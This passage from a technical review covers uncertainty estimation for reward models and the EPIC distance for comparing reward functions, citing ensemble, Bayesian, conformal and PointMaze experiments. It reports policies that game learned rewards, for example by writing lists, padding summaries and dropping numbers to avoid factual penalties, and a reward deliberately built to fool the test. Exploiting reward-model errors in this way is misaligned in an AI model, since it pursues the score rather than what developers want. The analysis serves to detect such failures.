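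Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turning each into a reward model five times. This gave them 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 performed almost identically. The largest summarization models, for example, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

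The differences appeared when one model picked the best of several replies and the others scored its choice. Models with a different pretraining seed scored the reply much lower than the model that picked it. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it higher than these did, which suggests they shared some of the first model's mistakes. In two of the three tasks, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time. An ensemble whose members share their pretraining can therefore disagree too little on the replies an optimizer would select.

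Ensembles also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, those chosen by the average score of five such models beat the initial model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language-model judge also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more cases in which longer optimization made the replies worse.

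All the ensemble members shared some errors. When a policy was trained for helpfulness using the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of replies in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. Policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Ensembles brought little improvement here, and pretraining the members separately hardly helped, probably because they all rewarded the same simple strategy.

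Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensemble members usually disagree about replies close to the boundary between good and bad. Far from the training data, the members may all extrapolate a slight preference, for example for longer summaries, in the same direction. Optimization moves the policy away from the training data, so low disagreement on the existing policy's replies is weak evidence about the optimized policy's replies.

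Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, so many use one shared network with several output layers, or heads. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze the network and trained ten heads on the same data. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the whole ensemble took up about as much disk space as one model.

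The ten heads still disagreed a good deal. On four sets of RewardBench comparisons, the variance of their scores for the preferred reply averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Part of that variance could come from constant offsets that don't affect preferences, but the variance of the margins was also substantial, so the heads differed in their preferences too. The experiment did not test whether the heads were wrong more often where they disagreed more.

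Shared features also limit what such heads can disagree about. If the frozen network gives a glass door and an open doorway the same features, all ten heads assign a margin of zero between them, so the spread is also zero. Full ensembles with separate pretraining can avoid this because each member learns its own features, but all the members may still learn the same wrong features.

There is little evidence that ensemble disagreement warns of a failure in advance. Sahoo and colleagues found that their ensemble disagreed most about the version that later scored worst for reward hacking. This is encouraging, but the result is based on only three versions.

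### Errors that every member shares

A bigger ensemble doesn't solve the problem of the glass door. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why by splitting each member's error on a reply into a part c that all J members share and a part u that is its own. If the parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

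Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The shared part, c, appears only in the first formula, so disagreement gives no information about it. For example, if an ensemble of five has Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.05, its error variance is 1.01 and its disagreement is 0.04. If another ensemble of five has Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, its error variance is 0.2 and its disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble has 20 times as much disagreement, but the error variance of its average score is about a fifth as large.

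Better statistics on the same scores cannot detect shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any amount to the true quality of a reply and subtracting the same amount from every member's error. All the scores stay the same, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. In the glass-door example, the mean margin of 1.4 could reflect a true margin of 1.4 with no shared error, or a true margin of −1 with a shared error of 2.4. Distinguishing these requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human label.

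The same analysis gives the number of independent members that an ensemble is worth. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, then J members reduce the error variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a test with reward models from several families, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. Mixing models from different developers seems a sensible way to lower the correlation, but the test could not compare mixed panels with panels from one family.

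Shared errors also matter more as the optimizer searches harder. Let v be the variance of the average score's error on a reply. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score overstates the reward of the highest-scoring of K replies by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, not counting any error that is the same for every reply to the prompt. With v = 0.25, this bound is 1.1 for 10 replies and 1.9 for 1,000. Adding ensemble members cannot reduce v below the variance of the shared error.

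Ensembles still help a little. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each combination picked one. All five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overstated the quality of their picks less. Penalizing disagreement between the models did no better than averaging their scores. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the results may differ for stronger models.

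### Bayesian last layers

Instead of training several heads, a developer can calculate how much the data constrain a single one. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the reward model's features, r = θᵀz, where z is the list of features and θ the list of weights. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible weights and narrows it with each comparison. The Laplace approximation describes the weights that remain plausible by a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting ones. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix

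H = λI + Σ wᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

In this formula, dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two replies in training comparison i, and λ sets how narrow the initial range was. The weight wᵢ is largest when the model puts the preference near 50%, because those comparisons are the most informative about θ. For a new pair whose features differ by d, the uncertainty of the margin is

s = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

The formula has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, but H grows with every comparison, so s depends on how much relevant evidence there is and not just on how unusual the pair is. For simplicity, suppose λ and every wᵢ are 1. If the pairs in 99 comparisons differed only by one unit in the feature "on carpet", the carpet entry in H is 100, and a new pair with the same difference has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1. If no pair differed in the feature "near glass", that entry is 1, and a new pair that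 differs only by one unit in that feature has an uncertainty of 1.

The result can be converted into a probability that the model has the order wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for the difference between a reply's reward and the average reward of a group of replies. For a margin m with uncertainty s, the probability is Φ(−|m|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The stacked crates had a margin of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1.27, which gives about 35%, close to the two members in five that favoured the other clip.

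The calculation takes little compute. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reports that it requires one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix with as many rows as there are features. But the method takes the features as given, so it has the same weakness as heads on a frozen network.

The most direct comparison of these methods so far is *RewardUQ* (2026), which tested four designs:

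- an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each of several passes and treats the varying results as an ensemble
- a Bayesian last layer

The researchers trained the methods on three preference datasets, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. They combined accuracy and confidence into one score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons.

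The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The two designs with frozen features did much better when the base model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose base model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the features during training. Improvements shrank as models grew, apparently because larger models were more often overconfident. For a developer who already has a strong reward model, a Bayesian layer or a set of extra heads is a reasonable first choice that takes little compute. The study did not train policies, so it did not test how well any of the estimates predict failure under optimization.

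The form of the labels may also limit the quality of these estimates. Preference data usually records only which reply won, so a pair where 51% of people prefer one reply looks the same as a pair where 99% do. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends keeping the degree of preference and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

### Models that output a distribution

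Another approach trains one network to predict a range of rewards. The simplest version outputs a mean and a variance for each reply. The variance estimates label noise, which is how much people's judgments differ. The network may still predict a small variance for content that was not in its training data.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) predict quantiles instead. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should fall below 90% of the time. Its training loss is 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high, so the loss is lowest on average when 90% of the ratings lie below the prediction. Wide gaps between the quantiles indicate an uncertain reward.

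The method then uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the intervals with held-out ratings. Suppose the quantiles divide the scale into 20 bins and the developer has 999 held-out replies. For each reply, the developer starts from the narrowest block of neighbouring bins and counts how many bins are needed to cover the actual rating. The developer then sorts the replies by this count, from lowest to highest, and uses the 900th count for new replies. If that count is 17, the interval for any new reply is the narrowest block of 17 bins. This interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time, provided the new replies come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

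To test the estimates, Pan and colleagues measured the squared error on the half of the test replies with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The first row of the table uses a random half instead.

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
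| Ensemble of separate models | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Quantiles with conformal prediction | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

All three estimates seem useful, and the new method has the lowest error on every dataset. But each method trains its own predictor, so some of the improvement may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. Comparing a model's error on the least uncertain half of its predictions with its error on a random half would separate the two.

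The bigger problem for a new environment is that the test replies came from the same datasets as the training replies. The 90% guarantee depends on that, and Pan and colleagues list severe distribution shift as a limitation. In the parcel office, intervals calibrated in the old building would be valid for more clips from there, but they could be much too narrow in the new building, and one couldn't tell this from the intervals alone.

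### Combining several sources of evidence

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons are likely to share the gaps in that data. Rewards learned from different kinds of evidence, such as demonstrations and written instructions, may fail in different situations. If they conflict, at least one must be wrong, so comparing them can reveal errors that an ordinary ensemble could miss.

The standard way to combine sources of information about a reward is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probabilities that each source gives to a candidate reward. This works badly when a source rests on a false assumption. Suppose one source puts the value of leaving a parcel at reception at 6 and another puts it at 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the two normal distributions gives a value of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The combined estimate has less uncertainty than either source,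 even though both sources give values near 3 almost no probability.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose a method whose reward estimate becomes more uncertain when the sources conflict. It simulates the behaviour produced by each of two rewards, mixes the two sets of trajectories in a random proportion, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this many times produces a distribution over rewards. In the environment where the method runs, optimizing any reward from this distribution gives at least as high a true return as optimizing the worse of the two original rewards.

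The guarantee does not extend to new environments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that in the original environment, the distribution only needs to contain a reward that leads to the right behaviour, whereas in a new one it should contain the true reward. They therefore offer a broader version that also includes rewards that take some feature weights from one source and some from the other.

They tested both versions in a small simulated kitchen. One reward gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave the reverse, and both gave 1 for pasta. Cake and toast need dough, and making dough uses up the flour needed for pasta. Under the first version, the agent made dough, since both rewards favoured a food made from it. Under the broader version, the agent kept the flour, because both 3-point values might be mistakes and pasta might be the best choice. The broader version is safer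 if the sources are unreliable, but gets less done if they are right. The method needs known dynamics and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, so it is not yet practical for large reward models.

### Testing an uncertainty estimate

Since the quality of these estimates varies so much, a developer should test one before relying on it. The test needs only existing labelled data. The developer holds out a whole domain, such as all the legal questions or all the clips from one building, trains the ensemble on the rest, and treats the held-out domain as the new environment. The developer then sorts the held-out labelled pairs by spread, divides them into groups, and checks whether the error rate rises with spread.

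Suppose two ensembles are each wrong on 20% of 1,000 legal pairs. The table shows the error rate in each group of 200.

| Ensemble | Lowest spread | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 35% |
| Y | 19% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 22% |

The random error on each figure is about 3 percentage points, so the rise for X is real, while the differences for Y could easily be chance. Both ensembles have the same accuracy, but only X's spread is a useful warning of errors. If the developer trusted only the two groups with the lowest spread, the error rate would fall to 10% with X and stay at 20% with Y.

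The ensemble is more likely to misrank pairs with a mean margin near zero, whatever the spread. The developer should therefore also check whether the error rate rises with the spread among pairs with similar mean margins. If it doesn't, the extra members add no information about errors beyond what one model's margin provides.

Label noise can hide a real relationship too. If people would contradict the recorded label on a quarter of the pairs, even a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong on that quarter. Collecting several labels per pair reduces the problem. It is cheaper to treat a stronger model's judgments as the truth, as Gleave and Irving did in their test. But Afrin and Shihab show that any noise in those judgments cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the ensemble members. The choice of judge can also change the result. The rank correlation between two judges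 they considered was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

*RewardUQ* provides measures that help find errors shared by the members of an ensemble. The developer puts an interval around the score of each reply in a pair and calls the prediction confident if the two intervals do not overlap. Shared errors can appear as confident but wrong predictions, so the developer measures the share of pairs on which these occur. A model that is never confident would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, so the developer also needs the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right.

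It is best to repeat the test several times, removing a different domain each time, and to include replies that won a best-of-n selection, as in the distance tests. The group with the lowest spread matters most, because a developer would accept its pairs without further checks. If that group has many errors in even one removed domain, low disagreement in the new environment is not enough reason to trust the reward there.

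## Comparing two reward functions directly with the EPIC distance

A developer may also want to compare rewards from different sources, such as one learned from demonstrations and one learned from preferences, or a learned reward and a slower but more trusted method of scoring behaviour. Gleave and colleagues devised the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance for this. It takes two rewards defined on the same states and actions and gives a number between 0 and 1 without training a policy. If one is the true reward, the distance measures how far the learned reward is from it. Developers rarely have the true reward, which limits the method, but the calculation is easiest to explain as if they did.

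### Why subtracting two rewards misleads

The simplest comparison is the average absolute difference between the two rewards over many transitions, but it doesn't reliably show how much they differ in their effect on behaviour. Some large differences in reward have no effect on behaviour, while some small ones change it a lot.

In the parcel office, the true reward is 10 for the recipient's desk (A), 6 for reception (B) and 0 for the loading bay (C). Suppose one learned reward gives 100, 60 and 0, and a second gives 10, 0 and 6, like the faulty reward in the earlier examples. Averaged over the three deliveries, the first differs from the true reward by 48 and the second by only 4. Yet a robot trained on the first does exactly what the staff want, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and keeps the policies in the same order.

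Potential shaping also changes a reward function's values without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, but a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it received a bonus for progress towards its goal but no penalty for moving away.

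Potential shaping prevents this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. If the potential rises towards the goal, the agent gains when it approaches and loses when it retreats. Over an endless trajectory, all the terms cancel except one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, potential shaping is the only added term guaranteed not to change the best policy.

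Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and all starting states, as long as the discount factor stays the same. The distance between them should therefore be zero under any useful measure.

### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

EPIC first canonicalizes each reward, which means rewriting it in a standard form that potential shaping cannot alter:

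C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here E is an average in which the states S and S' and the action A are independent random draws from distributions that the developer chooses. Each term has its own role:

- R(s, a, s') is the original reward for the transition.
- −R(s, A, S') subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so it lowers this average by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change.
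- γR(s', A, S') adds γ times the average reward for leaving s'. Shaping raises the reward for arriving at s' by γΦ(s') and lowers this term by the same amount.
- −γR(S, A, S') is the same for every transition. It cancels the average potential left over from the other terms, along with any constant added to every reward.

For example, suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, and both states have equal weight. Reward R₁ gives 1 for every transition that ends in Y. Reward R₂ is R₁ shaped by the potentials Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 2.

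| Transition | R₁ | R₂ | C(R₁) | C(R₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw values look quite different. R₂ appears to punish moving from Y to X and to be indifferent to staying at Y. Canonicalizing R₂ requires its average reward over transitions that start at X (1), its average over those that start at Y (−1), and its overall average (0). The canonical value for moving from X to Y is then 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Repeating the calculation for the other transitions shows that the two canonical forms are identical.

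EPIC then calculates the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

In this formula, ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values, and positive scaling of either set doesn't change it. The raw values in the table have a correlation of 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38, but the canonical forms have a correlation of 1, so the EPIC distance is 0.

A distance of 1 means the canonical rewards are exact opposites, while uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured how far random rewards lay from the reference rewards of two sets of simulated robot tasks and got 0.65 and 0.74. The square root also spreads out the low end of the scale, so a correlation of 0.98 still gives a distance of 0.1.

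When there are many states, the developer estimates the averages from samples. The developer computes the correlation over one batch of transitions, and the averages in the canonical form over a separate batch of states and actions. Gleave's group timed this on a simple task with five rewards. With 4,096 samples in each batch, all 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

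Those rewards were short formulas, however. EPIC pairs every transition with every sample in the other batch, which makes about 17 million combinations to score. A large reward model that scores 1,000 inputs a second would need nearly five hours. The study of random rewards used smaller batches of 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the averages, which the same model could score in a few minutes.

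### The same calculation for a language model

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on grids and simulated control tasks, but the idea also applies to reward models for language models. If an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, potential shaping adds the same amount to the score of every reply to a given prompt. This amount cannot be determined from preference data. The developer removes it by subtracting the average score for the prompt's replies from each reply's score.

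In the earlier example, two medical replies deserve 3 and 2 and two legal replies deserve 1 and 0, but the reward model gives them 3, 2, 6 and 5. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.71 and a distance of 0.92, which suggests that the reward model is almost the opposite of the true reward. If we subtract each prompt's average, both sets of scores become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the distance falls to 0.

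EPIC draws the action independently of the state, which here would mean scoring replies to the wrong prompts, such as a poem in answer to a legal question. The reward model was probably never trained on such pairs, so its scores for them could be almost anything. Averaging instead over several replies that a language model wrote for the same prompt removes the constant equally well. But this departs from EPIC's definition, so EPIC's guarantees don't automatically carry over.

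A similar difficulty arises in control, because the canonical form averages over transitions that may be physically impossible. Gleave's group considers this an advantage, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in a new environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions. The next section discusses the distance it proposes instead.

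### How the coverage distribution affects the result

The distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute the correlation. These come from the coverage distribution, which the developer chooses. The faulty parcel reward shows how much this choice matters.

Each delivery takes two moves, and both the true reward and the faulty one give 0 for the first move. Both rewards depend only on where the robot arrives, so canonicalization subtracts a constant from each, and the distance follows from the correlation between the raw values. Of the 100 deliveries in the office's records, 98 went to A, one to B and one to C. The table gives the EPIC distance between the two rewards for four coverage distributions.

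| Mix of destinations | Both moves of each delivery | Only the second move |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded (98, 1 and 1) | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Equal numbers to A, B and C | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The two rewards being compared do not change, but the distance between them ranges from 0.06, which looks excellent, to 0.60, which is not far from the value for uncorrelated rewards. The 0.06 is low because the rewards agree on many transitions, which is also why the average error on the same records was low in the introduction.

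An EPIC distance means little without its coverage distribution, and a cutoff that works in one environment may not work in another. Replaying the old logs is the easiest way to get transitions, but it is also the most likely to miss a fault in the reward, because the logs mostly contain behaviour that the reward already scores correctly.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm from optimizing the wrong reward. Suppose a policy is optimal for R₂ but R₁ is the true reward. Its regret is at most

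(16K‖R₁‖₂ / (1 − γ)) × D(R₁, R₂)

where ‖R₁‖₂ is the root mean square of R₁ over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two optimal policies do. It is the smallest number such that neither policy, at any time step, makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If a policy makes some transition that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

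Unlike the rollout method, the bound applies in environments that nobody has trained in. The new dynamics affect the bound only through K. In the office with the corridor closed, the faulty reward's best policy always goes to the loading bay. Moves to the loading bay make up one in 200 recorded moves, so K is 200. With equal numbers of deliveries to each destination and both moves included, K is 6. The low distance of 0.06 therefore comes with the larger K, which is more than 30 times the smaller one.

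As a number, though, the bound is very loose. Take a grid with nine states and five actions, and a coverage distribution that gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state. There are 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations, so if an optimal policy is certain to make one particular transition at some time step, K is 405. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is

16 × 405 / 0.01 = 648,000

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can lose more than 200 in total. For rewards with a root mean square of 1, the bound falls below 200 only when the EPIC distance is less than about 0.0003, and hardly any learned reward is that accurate.

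Part of the looseness comes from the proof, which rescales both rewards to a standard size and back, contributing a factor of 4, and allows for the worst possible error in each policy's return. The rest comes from covering impossible transitions. If each action in the grid leads to one known cell, only 45 transitions can occur, and covering just those cuts the multiplier to 72,000. But if moves can slip in the new environment, this narrower coverage distribution omits some of the transitions that matter. Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the correlation and the canonical form use different distributions, so the smaller multiplier is only a rough guide.

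For continuous states, Gleave's group replace K with a Wasserstein distance between the policies' transitions and the coverage distribution, and assume a limit on how sharply the rewards can change. In both versions, the regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does. This supports using EPIC to rank rewards, but the bound is too loose to certify any one of them. The bound also covers only optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no such guarantee for the broader worst-case regret discussed in the next section.

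A large distance doesn't prove that a reward will do harm, either. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does. All policies then get the same return, so the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) argues from a milder case in its own experiments that EPIC may separate rewards that are not equivalent but lead to similar policies. The goal-block reward that Michaud's group examined was wrong almost everywhere on the two-goal grid, but a policy trained on it was still good there.

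EPIC can detect differences that don't show up in the original environment. The two grid rewards from the introduction, which have the same best policy unless the floor is slippery, have an EPIC distance of 0.27. EPIC also distinguishes between rewards that differ only by redistribution over next states, such as the one that gives 11 for going straight and −9 for going sideways. A developer would want to know about both kinds of difference when the dynamics may change.

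### The PointMaze experiment

The main evidence that EPIC predicts how a reward will perform elsewhere comes from PointMaze, a simulated task in which a small mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. There are two versions with the wall in different places, and a policy trained in one runs straight into the wall in the other. Gleave's group learned four rewards in the training maze, all from synthetic data that they generated with the true reward:

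- one by regression on the true reward's values
- one from preferences between five-step clips
- two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations, one depending only on the state and the other on the state and the action

In the adversarial method, a policy called the generator trains alongside the classifier that contains the learned reward.

The experimenters then measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using three coverage distributions of transitions from the training maze. One came from a policy that moved at random, one from an expert, and one from a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 5% at each step. They then trained nine new policies on each reward in each maze and recorded the average true return, where values closer to zero are better.

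| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

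Policies trained on the two rewards close to the true one did well in both mazes, while those trained on the two distant rewards failed in both. The distances ranked the rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions. Distance and regret also fell together during reward training, so the evidence for the pattern isn't limited to the four finished rewards.

A developer who judged the adversarial rewards by their own generators would have wrongly trusted them. The generators earned −5.4 (state only) and −5.1 (state and action) in the training maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the same rewards, in the same maze, earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generator made but not on those a new policy makes while learning. EPIC flagged both rewards without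 the need to train new policies. The distances were above 0.5 even on the expert's transitions, where one might expect an imitation method to do well.

The experiment is still a fairly easy test. Moving the wall changes the dynamics, but every position in the unseen maze also exists in the training maze. The finished rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so they don't show whether EPIC can distinguish between two decent rewards. In the unseen maze, the preference reward led to a higher return than the regression reward despite its larger EPIC distance, so choosing the reward with the smaller distance would have been a mistake. The preference reward even led to a higher return than the true reward, and the gap was too large to be chance. Returns evidently also depend on how easily training can find a good policy, which EPIC doesn't measure.

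Later results are less encouraging. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation between EPIC distance and task scores, although it sampled transitions only from competent policies. In McKinney and colleagues' small grid, EPIC distance also grew while new policies did no worse.

Gleave's group also tried simpler measures. The most natural is to correlate each episode's return under one reward with its return under the other. This is easy and sometimes works, but shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every return, so if episodes start in different states, shaping can make the correlation almost anything. In a task where the agent accelerates along a line towards its centre, this measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. A third method used gradient descent to search for the shaped version of one reward closest to the other.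 Its comparisons on that task took 31 hours and gave a distance of 0.58 between another equivalent pair.

### A reward designed to fool the test

To look for weaknesses, Gleave and colleagues hand-wrote a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the true goal. Policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the unseen one, about as bad as policies trained on the worst learned reward.

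The table compares Mirage with the regression reward, which trained good policies. It includes the three coverage distributions above and four that the experimenters deliberately made unsuitable.

| Coverage distribution | Regression | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.034 | less than 0.001 |
| Mixture of random policy and expert | 0.026 | 0.397 |
| Random policy's states and actions, recombined at random | 0.128 | 0.042 |
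| States and actions made of random numbers | 0.398 | less than 0.001 |
| Random policy confined to a small square without the goal | 0.705 | less than 0.001 |
| Policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal | 0.206 | less than 0.001 |

Under six of the seven distributions, Mirage was closer to the true reward than the regression reward was. Only the mixture revealed the fault in Mirage. The random policy rarely got around the wall, and the expert went straight to the goal, so neither spent much time near the mirage state. The mixture used the expert's moves to get past the wall and then wandered, so it spent more time there.

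Every test based only on a reward's outputs has this weakness, but a wide confidence interval can be a sign of it. With the random policy, the interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, about 50 times as wide as the interval for the regression reward, because a few rare visits to the mirage state accounted for most of the distance. With the expert policy, the interval was tiny, so it didn't reveal the problem.

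Gleave's group recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Broader coverage is not always better, since most samples from the distributions that recombined states at random were impossible jumps. For a robot in a new building, the developer can collect transitions with the same existing, random and scripted policies used for the distance tests, again checking each source separately. The robot can also switch between the existing policy and random moves within a single trip, as in the PointMaze mixture.

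The expert in PointMaze was trained on the true reward, but a developer may not have such an expert. A policy trained on an older learned reward may never go near the places where that reward is wrong.

### When the true reward is unavailable

All these experiments compared learned rewards with a known true reward. Yu and colleagues note that distances are particularly suitable for evaluation when the data include true rewards, and researchers mostly use EPIC this way. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to show that fine-tuning brought image-based rewards closer to a known reward. But a developer who could write down the true reward usually wouldn't need to learn one.

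Asking people for the reward directly is rarely feasible because EPIC needs a value for every combination of samples in the two batches. Even the small version described above needs more than 100,000 values, and many of the combinations would be impossible transitions that nobody could sensibly rate.

The exception is a task with a simple yes-or-no goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and the learned reward also depends only on the state, EPIC needs only the correlation between the learned reward and the goal labels. Suppose a developer labels images from a new building, and 10% of them show a delivered parcel. The learned reward averages 0.3 on those images and 0.2 on the others, with an overall standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation is

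ρ = (0.3 − 0.2) × √(0.1 × 0.9) / 0.05 = 0.6

which gives a distance of 0.45. This requires one label per image and no judgments about impossible transitions, but it doesn't help with tasks where quality is a matter of degree.

For harder tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a costly proxy for the true reward once and comparing every learned reward with it. The proxy could be a model trained on a much larger set of human judgments. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within ε of the true reward, then

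D(learned, true) ≤ D(learned, proxy) + ε

If the proxy is within ε = 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, so a learned reward that is 0.40 from the proxy is at least 0.35 from the true one.

This is a good solution for a benchmark, where many research groups can use the same proxy. It helps a single developer less, because someone still has to establish ε, and ε must hold for transitions from the new environment. A proxy trained on a million judgments from the old building may be excellent there but no more accurate about glass doors than the reward it is supposed to check. If both make the same mistake, the distance between them will be small. The proxy therefore needs human labels from the new environment, though one set of labels can be used to check many rewards.

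Their other suggestion, which needs no stand-in for the true reward, is to learn several rewards with different methods or from different data, calculate the distance between each pair, and look for clusters. Gleave's group argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar answer. If researchers can then work out how one reward in the cluster operates, the regret bound gives them some assurance about the others.

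This would have worked in PointMaze. With the mixture, the regression and preference rewards were 0.026 and 0.057 from the true reward, so by the triangle inequality they were at most 0.083 from each other. The two adversarial rewards were at least 0.49 apart and at least 0.34 from either of the good ones, so the good pair would have been the only tight cluster. However, both good rewards had learned from error-free labels from the true reward. Rewards that learn from the same flawed human judgments could be just as close to each other and still be wrong.

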